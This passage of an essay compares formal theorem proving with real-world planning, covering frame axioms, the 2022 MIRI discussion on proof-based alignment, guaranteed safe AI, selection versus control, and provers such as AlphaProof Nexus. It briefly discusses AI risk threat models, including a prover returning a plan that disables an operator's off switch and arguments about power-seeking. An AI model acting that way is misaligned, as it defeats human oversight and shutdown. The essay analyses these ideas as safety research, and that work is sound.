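Variables reduce the number of axioms needed, so Green could state in a single axiom that every object his robot was not pushing stays put. The prover still had to apply the axiom to every relevant fact at every step of a plan, which Green expected to take a long time. He also pointed out that the axiom was not quite true, because an object the robot pushes can knock into another and move it.

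The SAT encoding reverses the frame axioms, so that a change in a fact implies that one of the actions that can cause it has happened. Its fourth line, that nothing except stacking puts A on B, is one of these axioms. Each time step needs only two per fact, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, so 2,000 replace the 99,700. Omitting them causes a worse error than in Green's method. A SAT solver accepts any values that are consistent with the formula, so it can set `onAB@1` to true and `stackAB@0` to false, which puts A on B without any action having stacked it there.

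A year after Green's paper, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), from the same institute, described a third approach. Its planner keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. Each action has a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and all other facts stay on the list. This removes the frame axioms but builds the assumption behind them into the program, namely that an action has no effects beyond those listed. That may be nearly true in a warehouse, but it isn't true on a street.

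This problem does not arise in mathematics. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, no later tactic can make it false. Green made the same distinction in his notation by giving arithmetical facts no state label.

### How hard the two problems are

In their standard forms, proving is harder than planning, although one might expect them to be equally difficult if they were the same activity.

Propositional STRIPS planning uses a fixed, finite list of facts, each true or false. Bylander (1994) studied it with two models that he described as impoverished compared with working planners and intended as tools for theoretical analysis. Deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable within that limit. The time can still be enormous. For example,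 the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three discs and more than a billion with thirty.

The search always ends, because n facts allow at most 2ⁿ states of the world and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. If a planner has ruled out every plan of up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps, it can report that there is none.

No such limit exists for proofs in Lean. Whether a statement has a proof there is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. This is because Lean can express statements of the form "this computer program eventually stops". If the program stops, Lean can prove it by following the run to its end. If it never stops, there is no proof that it does, assuming that Lean's logic is sound. A method for deciding which statements have proofs would therefore also decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that.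 A prover that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find any proof that exists, but there is no general rule for when it can stop and conclude that there is none.

The comparison is of limited use because it sets a deliberately simple planning language against all of mathematics. Planning in a language rich enough to describe arbitrary computer programs is undecidable too. Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to typical difficulty. Kautz notes that finding the shortest plan for a pile of blocks is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every case), but finding one at most twice as long as necessary is easy, and that people solve such relaxed problems all day with little conscious effort.

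As pure search, proving theorems is at least as hard as planning for the real world, so a need for more powerful search can't be what makes planning dangerous. A real-world planner also needs a good set of axioms about the world.

### Could a prover do the dangerous work safely?

This point was the main subject of an exchange in 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, had just published a long series of conversations, including the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The closing discussion thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), invited questions for them and three other researchers, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Rohin Shah.

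Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do better alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, would be dangerous however it did the work, because the work itself is so powerful. One commenter didn't see why. Part of the problem is *inner alignment*, or whether a trained system really pursues the objective it was trained on, and to the commenter this looked like a mathematical problem about the properties of certain functions. In the commenter's view, a strong enough theorem prover could solve it without knowing anything about the universe or us, and without steering the universe toward any outcome.

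The commenter imagined a theorem of the form "there is an optimiser f with property P", where P might be that f, while running, never creates other optimisers that defeat its purpose. A proof would then provide f and guarantee that it has P. This is Green's method with a safe AI design in place of a plan.

One reply began from the type of f. In the notation of programming languages, A→O is the type of a function that takes an action and returns an outcome. A function of type (A→O)→A takes a complete account of which actions lead to which outcomes and returns an action. The post *riffing on the agent type* credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with this formula as a first approximation to what an agent is.

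For the two blocks, the account might be a table with two rows:

| Action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| stack A on B | tower |
| do nothing | no tower |

An f of the right type takes the table and returns "stack A on B". If A is glued down, the correct table has "no tower" in both rows, so no f can return an action that builds a tower.

The theorem must require more of f than the obvious condition, which is that f picks the best action when given a correct description of the world. *Argmax*, the mathematical operation that goes through all the options and returns the one with the highest value, already meets that condition, so nobody needs a prover to find such an f. *(A → B) → A* had observed that argmax has exactly the type in the paper's title. Argmax is useless as a design because going through all possible actions would take far too long.

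One could ask for less, say an f that finds a reasonably good action within a fixed amount of computing. The reply in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* doubted that a prover would find one in time, but held that this would not save us even if it worked. The guarantee would still begin with "if we feed in a correct description of which actions have which utilities", and an "enormous chunk of the hard work" goes into that description. The reply gave four reasons:

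- Physicists do not yet know the exact laws of the universe.
- A usable description has to be much coarser than those laws anyway.
- Even with a good coarse description, it is hard to calculate what follows from an action.
- It is also hard to judge how good the result would be.

According to the reply, anyone who could do all four would have solved alignment and a good part of AI capabilities, and could describe an aligned system directly instead of using a prover to find one. The reply left open the possibility that some simple mathematical question is the only remaining obstacle to safety, but nobody had identified such a question or seemed close to doing so.

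According to a shorter answer, the idea would fail mainly because humans couldn't state the theorem, and to a lesser extent because the proof search would itself be dangerous. The commenter had offered both among several possible explanations of where the idea might fail. The answer's example was the theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate, inventing whatever technology this takes, without destroying the world. Anyone able to state that theorem, according to the answer, would already have done two and a half times the work of aligning an AI.

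The commenter replied, in a point that deserves more attention than it got, that the theorem was supposed to produce an optimiser that reliably pursues whatever goal it is given, which nobody currently knows how to build. It was never supposed to cover "without destroying the world". Such an optimiser would make the strawberries and very probably destroy the world in the process, but inner alignment would be solved. The strawberry answer doesn't really address this, because it is about stating a good goal. The remark about descriptions does somewhat better, because an optimiser that is reliable only when given a correct description of the world is not yet reliable in the world.

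Green's experience supports, on a small scale, the claim that most of the work lies in the description. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and completely known rules, and many of their versions led to no solution. With the robot, Green had to choose between levels of description. A special axiom about driving up ramps produced plans quickly but covered little else. General axioms about slopes, widths and solid surfaces would also let the robot recognise a new object as a ramp, but they slowed the search, and Green warned that the prover might derive a good part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem. The reply's second and third reasons therefore apply even to a room with a few boxes.

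The claim is weaker where people have built the environment to match the description. A microchip behaves according to its logical design because engineers spend a great deal of money to make sure it does. For such systems, the description is largely available in advance, and finding a proof can be the hard part. For open-ended tasks like the strawberries, little of the description is available in advance.

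### Guaranteed safe AI

One research programme accepts that the description is the main obstacle and proposes to write it anyway. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
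- a verifier, which supplies a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began to fund work along these lines under the name Safeguarded AI.

As in Lean, a powerful and possibly untrustworthy AI can search for the proof, because a simple checker will catch any errors in it. The world model has no such checker. If the model leaves out the glue, the certificate is still valid but the guarantee fails, as with the tower.

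The proposal does have an advantage over the strawberry theorem, because it asks mainly for proof that certain things will *not* happen. A vague model is enough for that, as long as it allows every outcome that could really occur. Suppose we weaken axiom 3 so that after `stack(A, B)`, block A is either on B or still on the table. This is true whether or not there is glue. We can no longer prove that there will be a tower, but we can still prove that A won't end up on the floor. However, the gripper could drop the block, and once we add the floor to the possibilities, we lose that guarantee too. Each possibility we add makes the model more trustworthy but lets us prove less from it.

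Whether the programme can succeed depends a lot on the domain. For a machine with a limited range of movement in a closed hall, there may well be a model that is both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. For an AI that invents new technology, the model would have to cover what that technology could do before anyone has invented it. A more capable search adds to the difficulty, because it can find more policies that pass the test only through a gap in the model.

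A narrower version of the claim from the MIRI discussion therefore holds: writing the description takes most of the effort for open-ended tasks. Guaranteed safe AI depends on there being useful tasks for which writing the description is feasible. Neither side expects the proof search to supply the description by itself.

### What turns a proof into a plan

The plan for the tower also fits into Lean, with the three axioms as hypotheses:

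```lean
theorem tower {Block State Action : Type}
    (A B : Block) (S0 : State)
    (stack : Block → Block → Action)
    (result : Action → State → State)
    (Clear : Block → State → Prop)
    (On : Block → Block → State → Prop)
    (clearA : Clear A S0) (clearB : Clear B S0)
    (effect : ∀ s : State, Clear A s → Clear B s →
      On A B (result (stack A B) s)) :
    ∃ s, On A B s :=
  ⟨result (stack A B) S0, effect S0 clearA clearB⟩
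```

The last line is the whole proof. Its first half is the plan, and its second half is the reason the plan works. A closed prover such as NanoProof could presumably find it with the same search it uses for olympiad problems.

`Block`, `On` and `stack` are only names here, and the theorem holds for anything that satisfies its hypotheses. If `Block` means "web page", `Clear` means "open for editing", `On` means "links to" and `stack` means "add a link", the same line is a plan for linking one page to another. The formal text is identical under both readings, so neither Lean nor a prover given only that text can distinguish them. It is a plan about blocks because somebody chose the axioms by looking at blocks, and because a person or robot will later carry out `stack A B` with a real gripper.

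The equivalence therefore does not support the idea that proof search is inherently safe, because a system restricted to proofs can still prove theorems about anything its axioms describe. If the axioms described an operator, a power supply and an off switch, a prover could return a plan that includes disabling the switch, without any change to the search or the kernel. The axioms would then contain what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, and the prover would do the planning.

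But the equivalence doesn't make AlphaProof a planner over real-world outcomes. When it works on a number theory problem, its hypotheses are about numbers, and no term in them stands for a switch. To get a dangerous plan from it, someone would have to give it a description of the world and then act on its output. The commenter in the MIRI discussion worried that these are only two commands. If the reply about descriptions is right, the first command would be very long for a closed prover, because people would have to write the whole description. A general language model has already learned a rough description of the world from its training text, so much of that work is already done for a prover built on one.

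## Predicting consequences: exact rules and an uncertain world

A planner relies on its description of the world to predict what its actions will do, whereas NanoProof runs each tactic in Lean and reads the result. That result is the exact next proof state, with every goal and hypothesis that matters for the rest of the proof.

A farmer choosing a day for the harvest, by contrast, can check how ripe the wheat is in only a few places. Her weather forecast may be wrong. If she waits and a storm flattens the crop, she can't go back and harvest earlier.

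Proof search in Lean still involves uncertainty, because the new goals may or may not have a proof. That uncertainty is about what follows from rules the program has in full, and more computing can reduce it. But the farmer can't use more computing to find out how ripe the wheat is in a corner she has not visited.

### Saving and restoring proof states

Kripner and Straka built an interface for NanoProof that lets a search restart from any intermediate proof state. *Keep the Proof State Live* (Shen and Shi, 2026) measured how much time such restarts take and how much of that time is avoidable.

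In this set-up, a proof sketch contains gaps, each marked with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A program tries seven standard tactics on every gap, so a sketch with four gaps produces 28 branches. Without saved states, every branch has to load Mathlib, which takes about 60 seconds, and then recheck the theorem up to the gap, which takes an estimated 18 to 735 seconds. The tactic usually needs between a few milliseconds and half a second, so more than 99% of the running time goes into rebuilding a state that Lean had already computed.

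Shen and Shi changed Lean's server so that a program can save the state at a gap and start many branches from it. Each branch needs little extra memory because nearly all of the state never changes. The branches share one copy of Mathlib's definitions and theorems, which take up 2 to 4 gigabytes, and differ only in their record of open goals and unknowns, which takes up a few kilobytes. One theorem with 35 branches took 44 minutes when each branch started afresh, one after another, and a little over two minutes from saved states. On 45 problems with hand-written sketches, the speed-up ranged from 5.6 to 50 times, with a median of 9.7.

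These figures come from a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, which could run only about two of the old-style branches at once, so the gain might be smaller on a large machine. But both methods prove the same theorems, because a restored state takes a different amount of time to produce than a rebuilt one but is the same in every way that affects the proof. Lean can also save the state between individual tactics and return to it when an approach fails.

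Physical experiments only approximate this. A biologist who repeats an experiment starts with different cells, and the room may be half a degree warmer.

### What a reset is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on being able to try again:

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 1% chance, all checked | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ | 0.993 |
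| One attempt with a 1% chance and no repeat | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A fixed plan of 100 steps, with each prediction 99% likely to be right | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |

The first result needs a reliable checker as well as repeated attempts. On average, five of the 500 attempts succeed, but someone who couldn't identify them and picked an attempt at random would have only a 1% chance of success. Assuming that the attempts are independent is also optimistic, since a prover that never proposes the key step may fail all 500 times for the same reason.

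The 0.37 applies to a planner that works out everything in advance and fails if any prediction is wrong. It also applies to a language model that writes a proof of 100 tactics without running Lean, if each tactic has a 99% chance of being right. But the model can try again, and ten independent attempts would raise its chance of at least one valid proof to 0.99. A prover that runs Lean after every tactic doesn't have this problem, because the state Lean returns is as exact after 100 steps as after one.

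Real-world planning is often more reliable than the table suggests. A chemist can test 500 compounds in 500 separate wells and discard the failures. A planner can also watch for errors and correct them. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 100-step plan succeeds with probability 0.90. The contrast with proof search is greatest for actions that one can take only once and that give no early sign of failure.

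### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski makes a similar distinction between kinds of optimisation. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and Demski asks what kind of space this is.

His main example of *selection* is simulated annealing. This algorithm starts with a candidate solution, changes it slightly, scores the result and repeats, accepting worse results less often as it runs. It can build and score any candidate in the space, a bad candidate does no harm, and only the final output counts.

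His main example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. It steers using its sensors and flies only one of its possible paths. Each turn affects where it can still go, and full information about the outcome arrives too late to be useful.

NanoProof's search looks much more like annealing than a missile. It tries many tactics, drops most of them and outputs one proof. But Demski doesn't define the two categories exactly. He tries several criteria and finds exceptions to each.

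In distinguishing selection from control, how easy it is to get feedback may matter more than how accurate the feedback is. A selector typically gets an accurate score for each candidate, while a controller learns the outcome when it can no longer change it. But a chess program can't score a move exactly, because it would have to follow every possible continuation, and Demski still counts its search as selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. If scoring takes no effort, a program can score every candidate and take the best. If scoring is impossible, the program has to get its only candidate right, which makes it a controller. Proof search is fairly close to the first case, since Lean can check a finished proof exactly, although it gives no score to a half-finished one.

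Another criterion is whether a choice affects later options. Trying one candidate in a selection process leaves the others as good as they were, while a controller's early decision can ruin its later options. The multi-armed bandit problem is an exception. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown but fixed odds, and playing one machine doesn't affect the rest. Demski still calls this control because the gambler really wins or loses money on every play.

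A tactic passes this test for selection even though a step like `exfalso` changes which tactics make sense next, because the earlier state remains available and the search can try something else from there. Demski makes the same allowance for local search, which evaluates only small changes to its current candidate but could still reach any point in the space.

Demski prefers to distinguish selection from control by whether an algorithm is offline or online. An offline algorithm only needs a good final result. Neural network training, for example, can produce nonsense for a million steps if the network works at the end. An online algorithm, such as the code behind a live website, has to perform acceptably throughout. Proof search is clearly offline by this test. Evolution is hard to classify because Demski is sure it is selection, but it looks much more like an online process. He ends "somewhat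 confused" about the issue and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

A chess program in a tournament can't take back a move, so from the outside it is a controller. On the inside it is a selector, because it chooses each move by examining many possible ones. According to Demski, putting search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a very powerful controller.

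Such a system can be judged as a selector, by whether it finds the best options according to its model of the environment, or as a controller, by whether it reaches its goals in the real environment. It can do well by one measure and badly by the other. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that a system with a wrong model may search successfully for plans and still optimise nothing outside itself, as happened to the robot with the glued block.

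The planners in the risk arguments are controllers that contain selectors. A closed prover also contains a selector, but it doesn't control a path through the world, at least while it works on a theorem.

### Search in a map and search in the territory

Demski suspects that the underlying difference is close to the one between a map and its territory, and others have since drawn the distinction that way. A woman with a lock and forty keys can try the keys one by one, which is search in the territory. Or she can measure the lock and the keys, enter the measurements in a spreadsheet and let a program find the match, which is search in a map. Both searches can use the same procedure of going through the keys in order and stopping at the first that fits.

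The spreadsheet takes work to set up, but she can make it before she knows which lock she will need to open, and she can reuse it for other locks. It also introduces new errors, since a measurement may be slightly off or she may pick up the wrong key at the end. Trying the keys in the lock avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on a description of the keys or the lock.

Proof search combines the advantages of both methods. When NanoProof runs a tactic, Lean applies it to the actual goal, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a description. The program can also easily copy, store and revisit that goal.

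Provers also use guides that can be wrong, such as a critic's estimate or a proof plan in ordinary language, which may rely on a false lemma. But the prover can test them in Lean without risk, and an error usually wastes only computing time, whereas the farmer loses her crop if her forecast is wrong.

### Does competence require a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent with a wide enough range of abilities must have a model of the world, so it cannot avoid the problems of an imperfect model by doing without one. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and reacting without an internal picture of the world.

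People use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an estimate, accurate to within a known limit, of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

Their theorem assumes the following:

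- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and the agent sees the whole state.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and either-or combinations of these.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

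If all this holds, someone who only observes which actions the agent chooses for which goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities with an error of at most

```text
√( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ( (n − 1) · (1 − δ) ) )        where P = P(s′|s, a)
```

If the true probability is 0.7, the failure rate is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. Longer goals and fewer failures reduce it.

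The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot can push a sticky door, and that each push opens the door with probability 0.7. We give the robot a choice of two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must show by its first action which goal it is pursuing. These are its chances:

| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better goal |
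|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |

A robot that always chooses the better goal switches goals at *r* = 7. An observer who sees the switch can conclude that a push works about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot. The robot can choose well for every *r* only if its behaviour reflects the actual probability that a push on the door works.

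Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be perfect at its task even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also stress that, for the agents it covers, their main theorem proves only that behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

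Real planners rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose actions at random, if the failure rate is below one half. The proof's assumptions limit how useful this result is for real planners. Its goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. There is also no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and nearly every real task has such a penalty.

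Lean is deterministic, so for an agent whose whole environment is Lean, P is always 0 or 1 and the error in the formula is zero. If the agent met the theorem's assumptions, its behaviour would encode Lean's rules exactly.

NanoProof doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. There are infinitely many possible proof states, and no tactic leads from a finished proof back to an open goal, although the search program can return to a saved state. More importantly, NanoProof has only one type of objective, which is to leave no goals open. The theorem requires an agent that can also steer towards a particular unfinished proof state on request. The complete system does contain an exact model of its environment, but only because Lean is part of the system.

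Even if a prover met every assumption, the theorem would require it to have only a model of Lean. The states in P(s′|s, a) are the states of the environment, which here are lists of mathematical goals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that skill at proving comes with a model of people or power supplies. But it sets only a minimum, and a prover built on a general language model starts with far more.

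The implication is much more demanding for an agent that must pursue many long-term goals in the real world. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

### Outside the problem or part of it

A planner in the real world must also account for being part of that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she has to think about herself as part of it.

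According to Demski and Garrabrant, four things make Emmy's position harder. She has no clearly defined inputs or outputs. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and change herself. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so things can go wrong inside her too.

A closed prover is in Alexei's position in most respects. Its inputs and outputs are text, and an ordinary theorem about numbers doesn't describe the prover. But Demski and Garrabrant imagine Alexei as so intelligent that he can be unsure which game he is playing, but never what a given move in a known game will lead to. A prover differs because there is no doubt about which rules apply, and all the difficulty is in working out where they lead.

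Demski and Garrabrant's *five-and-ten problem* shows what can go wrong when a proof search is about the searcher. An agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it decides by searching for proofs about its own behaviour:

```text
Agent:     search for a proof of
             "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and
              if the agent takes 10, it gets y"
           if there is a proof with x > y, take 5
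           otherwise, take 10

Universe:  the agent gets whichever bill it takes
```

It should obviously take the ten. But if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets 5.
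3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's logic can establish this much.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, whenever a logic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Every step is valid and a proof assistant could check it, but the agent still makes the worse choice. This happens because the theorem is partly about what the agent itself will do.

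When AlphaProof works on an Olympiad problem about integers, its output doesn't affect whether the statement is true. Lean doesn't guarantee this independence, which depends on the theorems people choose to give the prover. Someone could write a theorem in Lean about the prover's own code.

### Search as a costly action

A prover runs on a physical computer, so its search uses time, electricity and hardware. It can return to an earlier proof state, but it cannot recover the time it used on a useless branch.

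A prover does some control as well as selection. Demski himself points out that a clever search must keep choosing what to evaluate next. Each evaluation uses computing power that can't be recovered, so the selector contains a kind of controller, whose task is to reach the answer quickly.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 as *rational metareasoning*, which treats computations as actions and chooses them by their expected value. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes both opening a door and writing to a memory location as actions of an agent, since both may use the same time and energy.

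Suppose a navigation program can recommend a main road that takes 30 minutes or a back road that takes either 20 or 50, with equal probability. The back road takes 35 minutes on average, so the program should recommend the main road. It could first run a simulation that reveals how long the back road will take today. Half the time the answer is 20 minutes and the driver takes the back road, and otherwise the driver takes the main road as before:

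```text
value of the simulation = 30 − ( ½ · 20 + ½ · 30 ) = 5 minutes
```

If the driver has to wait more than five minutes for the simulation, it is better to leave at once.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) generalises this calculation to many search algorithms. One version applies to a program that must certify its answer before stopping and tries to do so with as little computation as possible. Proof search fits this description, with Lean providing the certificate. Tuisov also warns against confusing informative computations with useful ones, and constructs problems in which the most informative computation has only a tiny fraction of the value of the best one.

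Tuisov's framework also explains why trying a tactic differs from playing a slot machine. AlphaProof's selection rule gives a bonus to rarely tried tactics, an idea that comes from methods for bandit problems, where every play yields a reward. But trying a tactic during a search yields no reward, whatever score the program gives it, and is useful only if it leads to a better final answer. Hay and Russell had already argued in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that choosing which simulations to run is a selection problem and that the bandit model is less appropriate. Their selection-based methods beat bandit-based ones at Go.

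The metareasoning argument is right about the form of the decision. A prover that uses its critic to pick a promising branch chooses its thoughts by their consequences, in Arbital's sense, and doing so uses real resources.

But the search takes into account only very limited consequences. In Tuisov's framework, a computation matters only through its cost and its effect on the final answer. He explicitly excludes cases where a step of the computation changes the outside world, or where the system must act before the computation finishes. A theorem stays the same however long the prover takes. The farmer can't use this framework for a decision that takes her several days, because the wheat keeps ripening and the storm may arrive before she has decided.

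NanoProof's critic predicts only how deep the rest of the proof will be. More computing power would improve the chance of finding a proof, but nothing in the system represents computing power as something it could acquire, so Carlsmith's argument about power does not apply. NanoProof's users set the number of search iterations, and the search controls only how they are used.

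## Available actions: tactics and open-ended tool use

NanoProof can write infinitely many tactics. If the goal is to prove that a number larger than 100 exists, it can propose `use 101`, `use 102`, `use 103` and so on. But all these tactics have the same kind of effect, because Lean either rejects the tactic or returns a new list of goals.

The number of actions available to a system is a poor guide to what it can do. A dam controller might have only two, opening the floodgate and leaving it shut, but opening it affects the river, the fields downstream and the people who farm them.

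What matters is whether someone has confined the effects of the actions in advance:

```text
closed action space:   for every available action a,  effects(a) ⊆ E
```

E is a set of things that the actions may change, fixed before the system starts. For NanoProof, E contains the open goals in its search tree, the computing time it uses, and little else. An action space is open if nobody can name such a set, or if the set would have to include more or less anything. Openness is a matter of degree, since any action space is closed if E is the whole world. The useful questions are how small E is and what keeps the actions' effects inside it.

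In a shell, a tool for running typed commands, `python test.py` may do nothing except add up some numbers. If the computer has a network connection, the same command may also send a message or change a file on another machine. The list of possible commands is the same with or without the connection, so we can't determine from it what the agent is able to affect.

Even in a closed prover, only the search is confined. Once the program prints a proof, people can read it, publish it or build something that relies on it. Those effects depend on the readers, and the prover has no further actions available to influence them.

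### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, a group of four provers from Google DeepMind. All four use Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, whereas NanoProof uses a small network trained only for proving.

The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. Markers in the file show which parts the prover may edit. The *basic agent* then works in a loop:

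1. Gemini reasons about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file with a search-and-replace tool.
2. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, which Gemini uses for its next edit.
3. If gaps remain when Gemini ends the session, it adds a comment to the file about what it has learned.
4. A new session starts from that file.

Several copies of the agent can run at once without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

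The basic agent can only change proof text, so it is a closed prover, although DeepMind calls it an agent and its language model has learned about much more than mathematics. A broad model of the world and an open action space are therefore separate properties. NanoProof has neither. The basic agent may well have a fairly broad model of the world, since Gemini can answer questions about power supplies and off switches, but its action space is almost entirely closed.

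Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks the file. Sending text to Lean is therefore not inherently harmless. Tsoukalas and colleagues compile the files inside isolated containers so that malicious code can't do damage, which also helps keep the action space closed.

The *full-featured agent* adds two things. It can call AlphaProof to prove or disprove individual gaps, and its many prover subagents share a database of unfinished proofs, called sketches. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks seven sketches by how clear, plausible and original they are. The program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used for chess players, and scales these to a number *q* between 0 and 1. It then chooses the sketch to work on next by the highest score:

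```text
score = q + 0.2 · √( total visits ) / ( visits to this sketch + 1 )
```

Suppose the sketches have had 100 visits in total. A sketch with q = 1 and nine visits scores 1 + 0.2 · 10/10 = 1.2. One with q = 0.7 and a single visit scores 0.7 + 0.2 · 10/2 = 1.7, so the program tries that one next. AlphaProof uses a related rule to choose among tactics, but here each option is a whole draft of a proof. A single visit can involve 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof, each of which may start its own tree searches.

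Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with Erdős problem 125. The problem involves two sets of numbers, those that can be written in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1, and those that can be written that way in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. In the example, Gemini changed the answer in the file to "false" and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled all the gaps except one. Gemini rated that gap as too big, split it into smaller lemmas and called AlphaProof again, which proved them all.

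### What the Nexus agents achieved

DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on 353 open Erdős problems with existing formal statements, allowing up to 3,000 sessions on each. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the cost of the 344 unsolved problems, which Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge was a significant investment.

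The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms (for the Fibonacci numbers, these would be 0, 1, 1, 2). It proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly stated and previously unproven. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a later study of the same conjectures, the Nexus team put the cost at roughly $10 per solved conjecture on average and up to about $50 for the hardest few. *OEIS Open* also notes that the public repository contains 38 of the 44 proofs.

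DeepMind then tried simpler agents on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full-featured agent on two of the harder problems, 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others in the comparison. The result surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, because such simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the project. They attribute the agent's success to better language models and to the feedback from Lean.

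The comparison is limited because the basic agent attempted only the nine problems that the full-featured agent had solved, and not the other 344. It might have solved some of those, or it might have solved fewer than nine if DeepMind had used it for the original survey.

AlphaProof on its own, in tree-search mode, solved none of the nine, and neither did versions of the basic agent with smaller Gemini models. The basic agent succeeded because it used a strong general language model, and it had hardly any more freedom of action than NanoProof has. Its success suggests that broad training helps, although nobody has shown which parts of Gemini's training matter. It is no evidence that hard mathematics requires an open action space.

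### Planning with a graph of lemmas

A language model can also write down its plan and keep it. The prover in *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this, again using Gemini 3.1 Pro without any special training for Lean.

LEAP first attempts a direct proof of its goal. It writes an informal argument, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages. If this fails, it drafts a plan that lists several lemmas, and writes a Lean proof of the goal that assumes those lemmas. Lean can check this proof before the lemmas are proved, which confirms that they would be enough. LEAP then treats each lemma as a new goal and repeats the process.

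The result is an AND-OR structure like NanoProof's, except that different plans can share a lemma:

```text
theorem T
├─ plan 1:  lemma A  and  lemma B
└─ plan 2:  lemma B  and  lemma C
```

If LEAP proves B while following plan 1 and then gets stuck on A, it can switch to plan 2, reuse its proof of B, and prove only C. Kung and colleagues compared this with a version that kept separate trees and so would have to prove B again. Sharing proofs raised the number of problems solved from 12 to 17 out of 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and from 22 to 25 out of 30 easier ones.

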